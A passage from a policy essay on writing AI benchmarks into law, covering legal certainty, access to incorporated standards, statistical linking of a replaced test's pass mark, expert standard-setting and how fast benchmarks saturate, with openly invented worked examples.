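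The review clause is nearly as strong, even though a private group writes the test. The agency must have the power to reject the test, and it should record why it approved it. In the telecoms case, the FCC's chance to revise the private company's figures was enough. An agency would still be wise to run the benchmark itself, because a developer could challenge a decision that merely copied the publisher's claims.

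Drafters are most likely to go wrong with automatic updating. Congress has long used moving references, as in the drug definition, and a court might hesitate to put them all in doubt. But the original horseracing law failed in the Fifth Circuit because the FTC could not question a private body's policy choices, and a statute that bound everyone to the latest Chemistry Test would give an agency even less control. The harder edition that released all 30 models from audits would effectively be a policy change, while only replacing leaked questions with equally difficult ones would be much closer to "just doing arithmetic".

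Congress could make this clause much safer by letting an agency reject or change each new edition before it takes effect, as it did in part with toy standards. The same step would help in California and probably in New York, where the agency would then make the decision. State drafters could also name a fixed edition that applies if a court strikes down the automatic adoption of new ones. Without that fallback, a successful challenge could leave the law with no test, as happened in Pennsylvania until the legislature passed a replacement.

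A developer that picks tests for its own safety framework, as SB 53 requires, gains no power over anyone else, so the objection in Carter Coal doesn't arise. The legislature has imposed the duty, and the developer decides how to carry it out. The delegation is harder to defend if the developer's choice also determines whether the law covers its model. A developer could then avoid the law by choosing a test its model would fail, and a court in the EU might well find that the legislature had left an essential element of the law to the companies it meant to regulate. The AI Act avoids this problem because the Commission can place a model in the strictest tier whatever its developer's tests show.

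## Legal certainty when the test changes

An agency can have the authority to change a test and still lose in court because it gave developers no fair chance to learn about the change. The EU principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to find the law, understand it and predict how it will apply to them. US courts use two rules drawn from the constitutional right to due process. Fair notice protects people from punishment for something they could not have known was prohibited. The vagueness doctrine lets a court strike down a law so unclear that people have to guess what it means, or that officials can enforce it however they like.

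These rules restrict how an agency changes a test more than whether it can. A dispute over indecency on American television is an example. The FCC had long acted mainly against repeated indecency. In 2004 it extended its policy to single swear words and momentary nudity, and applied the new policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 in 2012 that the broadcasters had not had fair notice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*. Although the FCC hadn't penalised Fox, Justice Kennedy wrote that a company should not have to depend on an agency's mercy, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations* recounts. The ruling left the FCC free to revise its policy for later broadcasts. An AI agency could likewise tighten a test for future releases,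 but it would struggle to punish a developer for a release made before the change.

### "Commonly used" and "state of the art"

In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least the local "current rate" of daily wages. Employers in the same area paid different rates for the same work, so a contractor could not tell which rate it had to pay to avoid committing a crime. The "commonly used" benchmarks in California's SB 1047 had a similar weakness. Developers use dozens of benchmarks, a model can do well on one and badly on another, and there is no clear point at which a benchmark becomes commonly used.

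Courts tolerate vaguer wording when a law regulates businesses and carries only civil penalties, because a company can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a phrase means. EU courts also accept general terms that professionals can work out with advice. A law that referred to "commonly used" benchmarks would therefore have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge to it as a whole. But a developer might still defeat a particular fine by showing that other careful companies had read the phrase as it did.

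The phrase "state of the art" in the EU's Code of Practice is just as imprecise but usually causes less trouble, because it describes how well developers must test models they already know the law covers. A developer unsure whether its virology test is good enough can also run a harder one. The phrase in SB 1047 helped decide whether the law applied at all, so a developer unsure about that could only obey the entire law or risk a penalty.

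A regulator could make either phrase much safer by publishing a dated list of tests and promising not to penalise a developer for relying on a listed test before a stated date. The regulator could still add better tests, and developers would know how long their current results would count.

### Access to binding tests in the EU

Developers can't comply with a test they can't obtain, and outsiders can't check its results. The EU's leading cases on this concern tar in cigarettes. An EU directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide, and requires them to be measured using standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The EU has never published these standards in its Official Journal. The ISO method leaves open the tiny holes in a cigarette's filter, which smokers partly cover when they smoke. When the Dutch public health institute covered the holes, it measured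 tar at up to 26 times the official limit (DutchNews.nl, 2022).

In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to take such cigarettes off the market and to use a different test method, known as Canadian Intense. According to *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the first ruling, a law may refer to a private standard if the reference is "clear and precise and predictable in its effect", and the Court found that this one was. The ISO method bound manufacturers, who could get the official text through national standards bodies. It did not bind the general public, including the foundation, because the EU had not published it.

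The Court left the Dutch courts to decide whether the methods actually used to measure emissions complied with the directive. *Transparency and legal certainty of the references to international standards*, a Maastricht University commentary on the ruling, called the Court's reasoning "purposefully elusive". The Rotterdam district court then decided that nobody could enforce the ISO method against the foundation and that the method didn't fit the directive anyway.

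The case returned to the Court of Justice on appeal, and the foundation lost on the main point in April 2026. All the parties had seen the ISO standards, so the foundation could not insist on another method. But the Court held that people in the foundation's position must have access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The EU must pay for that access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standard, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026).

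Between these two rulings, the Court decided a case on harmonised standards, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P). The Commission had refused two nonprofits' request for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. In March 2024 the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest in reading them overrode the reasons for refusing. Access is still patchy. ILP Lab's *Report on opening technical standards and copyright* found that the Dutch standards body's portal offers limited free access to only some harmonised standards.

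None of these rulings abolished copyright in standards. CEN and CENELEC (2026), which sell standards through their national members, welcomed the April judgment and pointed out that the Court had again not decided whether copyright exists. The Commission could therefore probably write a privately owned benchmark into a delegated act without ending the owner's rights. It should expect to pay for free access, since protecting health and safety is among the AI Act's purposes. That access would have to include people who want to check developers' results, such as campaigners.

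### Access in the United States

US federal agencies may cite an outside document only if it is "reasonably available" to the people affected, but access can be poor in practice. Lisa Milice, who was expecting a baby, wanted to read the revised federal safety standard for infant bath seats. She could buy it for $56, visit a government reading room, or view it on the publisher's website, where she couldn't copy or print it. She argued that binding law should be free to read. In *Milice v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Judge Rogers (2021) explained that the federal appeals court in Washington did not decide that question because she had filed 153 days after the rule was published, and the deadline was 60 days.

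A price of $56 wouldn't trouble an AI developer, but the people a law protects also need to be able to read the standards it cites. In *Taking Public Access to the Law Seriously*, Mendelson (2015) argues that parents choosing an infant swing, or families living near a pipeline, need to read a safety standard to decide whether it protects them well enough. She adds that publishers have already stopped offering some editions that regulations still cite, which probably makes those rules hard to enforce. The same could easily happen to an AI law if a benchmark's owner took down the old questions after releasing a new edition.

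US courts disagree about whether a standard keeps its copyright once a law adopts it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) explains. In 2002 the Fifth Circuit held that model building codes entered the public domain when two Texas towns adopted them. The Second Circuit had held in 1994 that a guide to used-car prices stayed under copyright even though state law used its figures to set minimum insurance payouts. The price guide is the closer comparison for many benchmarks, because its publisher made it for other customers and the law only used its figures.

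Courts have recently mostly avoided that disagreement by relying on fair use, which permits some copying of protected works. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington upheld a ruling that let the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org post 184 standards online. In April 2026 the Third Circuit ruled similarly on UpCodes, a company that posts building standards for free and sells extra search tools. That decision was preliminary, and the court wanted more evidence on lost sales, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026).

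Congress may settle the matter in the publishers' favour. The Pro Codes Act, which senators introduced in March 2026, would let standards keep their copyright if the public can access them, according to the Office of Senator Coons (2026). Library groups object that nobody should own the law. ARL, which represents research libraries, says the bill would make it harder for libraries to give the public access to the law.

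The 2025 House version would require free online viewing, but not printing or downloading. That is enough for someone who only needs to read a building code, but a developer has to run a benchmark's questions, often thousands of them, through a model. A law that made a benchmark binding would therefore have to guarantee a usable copy or a way to run the test. Open access also makes contamination harder to prevent, because published questions can more easily end up in training data.

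### An invented model during a change of test

Suppose a law requires an audit of any model that scores at least 80 percent on the 2027 edition of the Chemistry Test. A developer trains a model called Heron in late 2028. Heron solves 390 of the test's 500 problems, or 78 percent, so the developer releases it in February 2029 without an audit.

On 1 March the agency publishes a rule that replaces the test with the harder new edition and sets the mark at 50 percent. The rule takes effect on 28 August, 180 days later. Heron scores 53 percent on the new edition. The agency may have chosen the new mark carefully, but two tests rarely agree about every model near the threshold. What happens to Heron depends on which models the new rule covers:

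| Models the new rule covers | Effect on Heron |
|---|---|
| All models released since 1 January 2029 | The developer has already broken the law |
| All models still on offer on 28 August 2029 | Heron needs an audit by that date |
| Only models released on or after 28 August 2029 | Heron is exempt |

The first version is retroactive and would probably fail. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can't make retroactive rules unless Congress expressly allows it. EU courts allow retroactive rules only in narrow circumstances. The developer had no notice of the new test when it released Heron, so it could also rely on the television case.

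The second version upsets the developer's plans, but courts would usually accept it because it applies only to what the developer does from 28 August. Companies can't generally expect the rules to stay the same. In the EU, they have a stronger claim if an authority gave them a specific assurance, such as a letter promising that Heron would not need an audit before 2030.

The main question is then whether 180 days is long enough. If 20 developers need auditors by the same date, some may not find one in time. The EU allowed much less time with its Code of Practice. Under the AI Act, the code was due about three months before developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission published it only 23 days before. Developers of general-purpose models that were already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

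Under the third version, Heron's developer has complete certainty, but other developers have a reason to rush out their models by 27 August. An equally capable rival released in September would need an audit that Heron never gets. This difference in treatment might be acceptable for a paperwork duty, but it is hard to justify if the audit exists because the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

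### Updates to an exempt model

The developer updates Heron in November 2029. If the law exempts older models, it must define when an update creates a new one. Treating every update as a new model would give the developer a reason to put off safety fixes. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, raises this problem and objects to adding the compute for a modification to that for the original model, because a small safety change could push a model over 10^25 FLOP. But if no update counted, a developer could release a far stronger model under the old name.

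A better rule would end the exemption once the updated model scores clearly higher than the original. The comparison should always be with the version released in February. Otherwise, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without ending the exemption.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. A draft of the EU code let developers skip some safety work for a modified model if it scored no higher than the original on state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability. The submission proposed requiring this in only a majority of categories, which would be four of the six it suggested. A developer could then make its model much better in the other two, such as acting autonomously and writing software, and still meet the condition. For Heron, the natural comparison is the Chemistry Test, because the law is about chemistry.

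### When a model leaves regulation

Suppose the mark rises to 60 percent in 2031, and Heron still scores 53. The developer needs to know whether its duties end automatically and which ones continue. If a serious incident happened the day before the change, the developer should still have to report it. The proposed FRONTIER Act deals with this by applying a new threshold only to duties that arise after the threshold takes effect.

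A relative standard like the EU's makes the end date harder to predict, because it depends on what other companies release. A developer could reasonably think that its model had left the strictest tier while the Commission thought otherwise. The regulator could prevent this by publishing a decision that names the model and the date on which the developer's duties for it end. It could also set a lower mark for leaving the tier than for entering it, such as 45 percent to leave and 50 percent to enter, so that a model near the threshold would not move in and out with every small change to the test.

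### Benchmark turnover and outdated rules

The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues that benchmarks change too quickly to provide legal certainty. It says the law can't yet rely fully on them because they saturate, developers keep replacing them, and there is no standard way to use them. It proposes capability tests as an "optional alternative" to compute thresholds.

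The objection is strong for a developer planning a model a year ahead, since it can budget for compute but can't know which tests will still be in use. It is weaker as a reason to keep relying on compute, because the submission itself calls capability evaluations the best metric, expects them to be more "future-proof", and concedes that there is no standard method for counting training compute. If only developers could choose the optional alternative, they would use test results to get models out of the strictest tier, and capable models trained with little compute would stay outside it.

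A fixed rule can also defeat reasonable expectations once it is out of date. A developer that reads the AI Act's reference to the "most advanced" models would not expect the strictest tier to include an ordinary one. The submission made a similar complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold and asked the Commission to raise it tenfold, ideally before developers' duties began in August 2025. Industry was evidently willing to accept a sudden change that reduced its obligations. Bertuzzi pointed out that by April 2026 the threshold still reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier.

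The people a law protects have expectations too. Smokers could reasonably assume that the legal limit on tar was related to the amount they inhaled. In its 2022 ruling, the Court of Justice refused to judge the directive's validity by the studies presented to it, because they were newer than the directive, which dates from April 2014. On that reasoning, a court won't strike down a test because of later evidence that it has become obsolete, so the legislature or the agency has to replace it.

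Leaving a rule unchanged doesn't give developers much certainty either if it might change at any time. Developers could see that experts and EU governments wanted a new compute threshold, but they couldn't tell whether the Commission would adopt one.

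## Replacing a test without moving the legal threshold

An agency that replaces a test has to choose a pass mark for the new one. Keeping the old number can change the law by accident, as happened when the switch to the harder Chemistry Test released all 30 models from audits. To avoid this, the agency needs to find the score on the new test that requires the same ability as the old mark did on the old one. Statisticians call this linking.

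### One scale for two tests

Linking usually relies on models that have taken both tests. Their results show how much harder the new test is, so the agency can place both tests and all the models on one scale of ability. A common formula for a model's expected score is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is its steepness, or how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the agency can give the old test a difficulty of 0.

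Suppose a law requires an audit of any model that scores at least 90 percent on the old test, and both tests have a steepness of 1. The agency converts the mark in three steps:

1. It finds the ability that the old mark requires. Rearranging the formula gives C = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.
2. It estimates the new test's difficulty from the shared models. Say the answer is 3.
3. It puts both numbers into the formula, so p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.80)) = 0.31.

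The new mark is therefore 31 percent. Three invented models show how the second step works:

| | Ability (C) | Old test (D = 0) | New test (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 1.00 | 73% | 12% |
| Finch | 2.00 | 88% | 27% |
| Legal threshold | 2.20 | 90% | 31% |
| Crow | 3.00 | 95% | 50% |

The agency sees only the models' scores. If it converts each score to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), all three models drop by about 3 on the new test, which is the difference in difficulty. It can't subtract a fixed number of percentage points instead, because Wren and Finch lose 61 points and Crow loses 45.

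If the agency had kept the 90 percent mark for the new test, a model would have needed an ability of 5.20 to reach it. That would have been like raising the mark on the old test to 99.4 percent, and Crow would no longer have needed an audit.

### A model near the line

The estimate of difficulty is never exact. If the true value of D is 2.7, the equivalent mark is 38 percent, and if it is 3.3, the mark is 25 percent. A model that scores 33 percent needs an audit if the estimate of 3 is right, but not if D is 2.7. Its developer can't settle this by running the test again, because the uncertainty is about where the mark should be.

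The range corresponds to marks between 87 and 92 percent on the old test. It looks wider on the new test because that test spreads models out more at this level of ability, which is a good reason to adopt it. Still, the error affects every developer at once. *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* (Dorans, Moses and Eignor, 2010) similarly warns that one faulty conversion can affect everybody's exam score.

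The agency could choose 31 percent and accept mistakes in both directions. If it worries more about missing a dangerous model, it could choose 25 percent and audit some models that would have been exempt under the old test. A better rule might be to require further testing of any model between 25 and 38 percent, since few models are likely to fall there and a second test could settle many of those cases.

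The new test's steepness adds to the uncertainty. The equivalent mark would be 17 percent if the steepness were 2 instead of 1, and 40 percent if it were 0.5.

Real links are often too weak to rule out such differences. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared scores on MMLU with scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using the six models in the record with scores on both. On the log-odds scale, the ratio of the new test's steepness to the old one's was 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.16. That range is consistent with equal steepness but also with fairly large differences. If the shared models in the invented example averaged 50 percent on the old test, the same interval would put the new mark anywhere from 22 to 39 percent, even with no other error.

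The equivalent score also depends on the formula. When Costa used raw percentages instead of log-odds, the slope was 1.31, so a law that called for an "equivalent score" without specifying a method would be open to dispute.

Costa also checked METR's move from version 1.0 to 1.1 of its time-horizon test, using seven models scored on both versions. Each doubling of a model's time horizon on the old version went with roughly a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so an agency couldn't have converted a threshold in hours by multiplying it by a constant. Costa estimates that the two comparisons would need about 23 and 31 shared models to detect a 10 percent difference in slope, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores.

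### How exam boards keep marks comparable

Exam boards have the same problem whenever they write new questions. Kolen (1988) describes two students who apply for the same scholarship after taking a test on different dates. The one with the higher score may just have had the easier version.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes several ways to correct for this. One group can take both versions, or the board can randomly give each student one version, so that a difference in average scores comes from the versions, not the students. If different groups take the two versions, the board can include shared questions, called an anchor, to measure how much the groups differ in ability. The SAT, the American university admissions test, first used an anchor in 1941.

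The board can then match scores by rank. If 20 percent of a group score at least 90 on the old version, the equivalent mark on the new version is the score that 20 percent of the same group reach. This works without the logistic formula. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, used rank matching to convert one of its thresholds from 12 points on one AI index to 94.7 on a second and 5.0 on a third.

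An unchanged AI model can start fresh on each of two long tests, whereas a student may get tired or learn from the first. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) adds that every model can answer every question, which is rarely feasible with people, so the link between the tests can be based on much more data.

However, exam boards usually link versions that they built to the same specification. Moses reserves the term "equating" for links that meet strict requirements. The two versions should measure the same ability under the same conditions, with equal and high reliability. The conversion should not depend on which group supplied the data, and test-takers should have no reason to prefer either version. Scores are then interchangeable. The conversion must also work in both directions. This rules out ordinary regression, because its predictions lean towards the average. An agency that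 used regression to convert a mark to the new test and back would not get the original mark.

A much harder AI benchmark won't meet all these requirements. The closest equivalent in education is joining tests for different school grades on a single scale. Moses reports that researchers have called such scales a "ruler that bends". A pupil's measured growth can depend on the content of each test and on the statistical method. Agencies should therefore treat a linked mark as an estimate and publish its margin of error.

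### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, uses the logistic formula to link many benchmarks at once. Its methods paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because few models have taken every test. Two benchmarks with no models in common can still be linked through other benchmarks. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores.

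The current version covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's overview. It estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit, and reports the average with a 90 percent interval. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after adjustment, since scores near either end reveal little about ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

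Epoch AI's documentation shows why difficulty alone isn't enough to convert a mark. Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 but very different steepness:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (steepness 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (steepness 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A legal threshold at an ECI of 150 would therefore mean 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. An agency that switched from WeirdML to ARC-AGI but kept the mark at 59 percent would lower the threshold by about three ECI points.

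There is good evidence that the index measures something real. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with a separate measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. The two measures still typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly three months of progress at the frontier by the paper's figures. The index is therefore good at showing broad trends but less reliable for classifying a single model near a threshold.

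A public body can build such a scale too. CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, treats each benchmark question as a separate item and gives equal weight to five subject areas. CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at 800 points, plus or minus 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46. A legal threshold of 775 would fall within both intervals, so CAISI couldn't say with confidence which side of it either model was on.

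CAISI also still uses older tests to calculate its scale, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam among these "historical" benchmarks. An agency could likewise stop using a test in new evaluations but keep its old results in the calculation, so that new and old scores stay comparable.

### Leaked answers and missing overlap

Contamination of the old test can distort a link even if the new test is clean. Suppose leaked answers raise Finch's score on the old test from 88 to 92 percent, and Finch is the only shared model. The new test would then look 3.4 units harder instead of 3, and the equivalent mark would fall from 31 to 22 percent, so the law would start to cover weaker models.

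Leaked anchor questions cause the same kind of error. Newer models do well on them from memory, so they look more able than they are. When these models do worse on the fresh questions, the agency concludes that those questions are harder than they are and sets the mark too low.

An agency can reduce this risk by using shared models trained before the old test came out. But these models may be too weak to score near the threshold, where the link needs to be most accurate. The agency would do better to link the tests soon after adopting the old one, before models have trained on its questions, or to keep some of its questions private for linking.

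Saturation is another reason to start early. On a 500-question test, the difference between 98 and 99 percent is only five answers, but on the log-odds scale it is 0.7 units, more than twice the error that moved the example's mark between 25 and 38 percent.

The same problem occurs when models score near the bottom of a new test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that the index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them. An agency using that estimate would set the threshold score too low. It could correct the score once stronger models had taken the test, but developers would then face another change.

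Sometimes two sets of tests share too few results for their scores to be compared. After Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced the tests on its public leaderboard, ability estimates from the old and new versions were not comparable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that one benchmark, Big Bench, could have helped link the versions because it was partly comparable across both. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. According to the web note *Epoch AI*, its data overlap so little with the public data that the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

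More sophisticated statistics don't necessarily help. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested these methods in 18,000 simulated conditions. The methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable model rankings and unreliable estimates of question difficulty when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly spread. Both problems are common with frontier models, which are few and tend to have similar abilities.

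Models can also become unavailable before an agency can use them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lost access to one partway through the study when its provider restricted an old version. An agency could keep its own copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download. But it would still need their scores on the old test, and none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's record had a METR time horizon.

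### Different abilities and different conditions

Putting two tests on a single scale means assuming that models that do well on one tend to do well on the other. If the tests measure different mixtures of skills, the conversion between their scores depends on who took them. Mathematics made up 25 percent of one combined score on the ACT, another American admissions test, and 50 percent of the SAT score that researchers matched it to. Moses reports that the conversion differed for male and female students, largely because of this difference in weighting.

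Models from different AI developers differ in similar ways. Claude models score higher on SWE-bench Verified than the ECI would predict, and several score lower than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If an agency replaced a coding test with an image test and linked the two using mostly Claude models, it would overestimate the new test's difficulty and set the threshold too low for other developers' models.

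Shared models should therefore come from several developers. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses a related safeguard when it selects benchmark questions. It splits the developers into two halves, chooses questions using models from one half, and uses those questions to score only models from the other half, so no developer's results affect which questions its models are scored on.

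A general index is a poor substitute for a test of one dangerous ability. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its field. A model built to design proteins could score well below a general threshold and still worry a biosecurity regulator. CAISI rates cyber abilities on a separate scale. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to a model released in December 2025, but its cyber abilities matched those of a model released two months later.

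Changes in prompts, tools or grading can look like changes in difficulty. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by GLM-5.2's developer and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Many newer benchmarks also use another AI model to grade answers. In the essay-marking study *LLM Judges as Raters*, replacing the grader with a newer model from the same family shifted scores by up to 13 percent of the scale.

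The study recommends fixing the grader's version and regularly re-marking the same set of answers to detect changes. Re-marking a set of 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts. The shared models need similar checks, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, reports that unusual patterns of answers can reveal such changes.

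### Who maintains the scale

A statute could avoid naming benchmarks by setting its threshold as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), such as 150. Epoch AI would then choose the tests, and its choices could move models across the threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight, even though the questions stayed the same. Epoch AI also says the two models that fix the scale "may be revisited". If it chose new reference values, a score of 150 could represent a different level of ability.

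The organisation's independence would matter too. Epoch AI has full rights over the index, but Google DeepMind funded the methods paper, some Google DeepMind researchers helped write it, and Google's models would be subject to the threshold. This doesn't mean the index favours those models, but a rival developer would raise Google's involvement in court, along with the constitutional objections to delegating power to a private body.

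The code is public, so an agency could run a fixed version itself with its own data. It would then control when the scale changed and could test whether a proposed update moved any model across the legal threshold. It would still need staff who understood the method and permission to use any private test data.

Developers may try to influence the choice of tests as well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it looked closer to a model released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and an agency that links tests should do the same.

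### Setting a new mark by expert judgment

Linking preserves the old threshold, including any mistakes in it. If the old test was obsolete, an exact conversion would carry the fault into the new test, so the agency has to set a new threshold.

Education has methods for this too. *Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) distinguishes between a performance standard, which describes the minimum acceptable level, and a passing score, which expresses it as a number. An AI statute could set the standard, such as solving chemistry problems about as well as an experienced chemist. A panel of experts would then work out what score a borderline candidate should get.

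In one method, the panel decides which wrong answers a borderline candidate could rule out on each multiple-choice question. A candidate who can rule out two of five options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. On a test of fifty such questions, the expected score is about 17, which becomes the passing score. This method tends to produce low passing scores, and it works only for multiple-choice tests.

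In another method, experts sort questions by difficulty and importance, then estimate what percentage of each group a borderline candidate should answer correctly. Cizek's example uses five experts and a 100-question test. Weighting their estimates by the number of questions in each group gives a passing score of 75.26 percent, which rounds up to 76 correct answers.

The panel has to use judgment to choose a passing score, because there is no true score to discover. Critics in the 1970s called the process arbitrary, and Cizek defends it as a careful way to make a judgment that somebody has to make. The panel only recommends a score, and the responsible authority can reject or adjust it. For an AI law, this arrangement keeps the decision with an official who has to explain it.

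Experts may find a borderline model harder to imagine than a borderline student, because a model can solve a difficult problem and fail an easy one. Where the law refers to human ability, the agency can avoid some of the guesswork by giving the new test to experienced chemists and using their average score. But this costs more, and the result depends on which chemists take part and how much time they get.

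An agency can also use both linking and a panel, and compare the results. Suppose linking gives a range of 25 to 38 percent and the panel recommends 50. The results may differ because the new test measures something different from the old one, or because the panel thinks the old threshold covered too many models. If the panel thinks the threshold was too broad, adopting 50 percent would exempt models that the law now covers, so the agency should openly propose it as a change in the threshold and check that it has the power to make that change.

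## How often tests need revising

The best-known capability tests have stopped distinguishing between leading models after roughly one to two years. If a law names a test, officials have to review and replace it within that time, or the law will rely on an outdated test for part of every review cycle. In most official procedures for updating a test, the delay between choosing the test and giving it legal force is a bigger problem than infrequent reviews.

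### How long tests have lasted

In the table below, a test has stopped separating leading models when their scores are too close to tell them apart and the best score is within about ten points of the maximum. These are Akhtar and colleagues' two conditions for saturation, with the ten-point figure added here to define "near the ceiling". The dates show when published evidence suggested that a test met both conditions, so it may have met them earlier.

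| Test | Released | Best score found | Stopped separating leading models? | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | March 2021 (the problems) | 99.2% (2025) | By late 2025 | Under 5 years |
| GPQA-diamond | November 2023 | 95.5% (September 2026) | Around the end of 2025 | About 2 years |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 92.4% (September 2026) | By September 2026 | At most 27 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Above 90% (2026) | Unclear | 18 months until OpenAI dropped it |
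| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | 87% (June 2026) | Not by June 2026 | More than 18 months |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 53% (mid-2026) | Not by mid-2026 | More than 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 90% (July 2026) | Probably by July 2026 | About 16 months |
| METR's software tasks | March 2025 | No maximum score | Early 2026 | About 1 year |

The date for GPQA-diamond comes from Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. He said in the group's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the test was only really saturated in the winter of 2025, and he considers lasting two years impressive. Experts had checked each other's questions, and the test remained unsaturated when reasoning models arrived and saturated several mathematics benchmarks at once.

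METR's tasks have no maximum score, so their results have to be read slightly differently. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), leading models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks by early 2026. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and calls the result competitive with earlier leaders. The model also scored 97.5 percent on the original ARC-AGI, which Akhtar and colleagues had listed among the tests that resisted saturation.

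SWE-bench Verified lost its value for a different reason. OpenAI dropped it because of leaked answers and faulty problems, so the 18-month figure is how long the test stayed trustworthy.

In mid-2026, models still had plenty of room to improve on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions. The best model at its release scored 13.4 percent, and a later leader scored 44.7 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* then reported 53 percent for Claude Fable 5, although that model refused 9 percent of the questions. There is less room to improve on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI mostly keeps private. All models scored below 2 percent when it came out, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached 87 percent on the main set, and stronger models have appeared since, so the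 test may well no longer distinguish the top models.

Eight famous tests overstate how long a typical test stays useful, because people remember the ones that lasted. The host of Epoch AI's podcast said that most benchmarks last months, and really good ones a year or two. A test's age is also a weak guide to whether it is saturated, so officials can't set one standard lifespan for all tests.

A law also gets only part of a test's useful life, because officials usually choose a test that is already established. Hobbhahn and colleagues judged GPQA-diamond clearly unsaturated in February 2025, when it was 15 months old. A regulator who selected it that month would have had about ten months of use from it.

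How long a test lasts before it saturates matters most for laws that try to identify the leading models, because a saturated test can still be used to check whether a model meets a threshold far below the top scores.

### The share of time a test is stale

A simple formula shows how reviews and delays combine. Suppose a test stays useful for L months after officials select it. They review the choice every T months and pick a new test each time, and each new test takes D months to gain legal force (the update lag). Every test is then in force from month D to month D + T after its selection, when the next one replaces it. It goes stale at month L, so the law relies on a stale test for D + T − L months out of every T:

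share of time stale = (D + T − L) / T

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

Suppose a test goes stale 18 months after officials select it (L) and they select a new one every 12 months (T). If they select a test on 1 January 2027 and the lag is 12 months, it takes effect on 1 January 2028. It goes stale on 1 July 2028, and its replacement takes effect on 1 January 2029. A stale test is therefore in force for six months out of every 12, or 50 percent of the time. With a six-month lag the share falls to 0, and with an 18-month lag it rises to 100 percent because each test is already stale on the day it takes effect.

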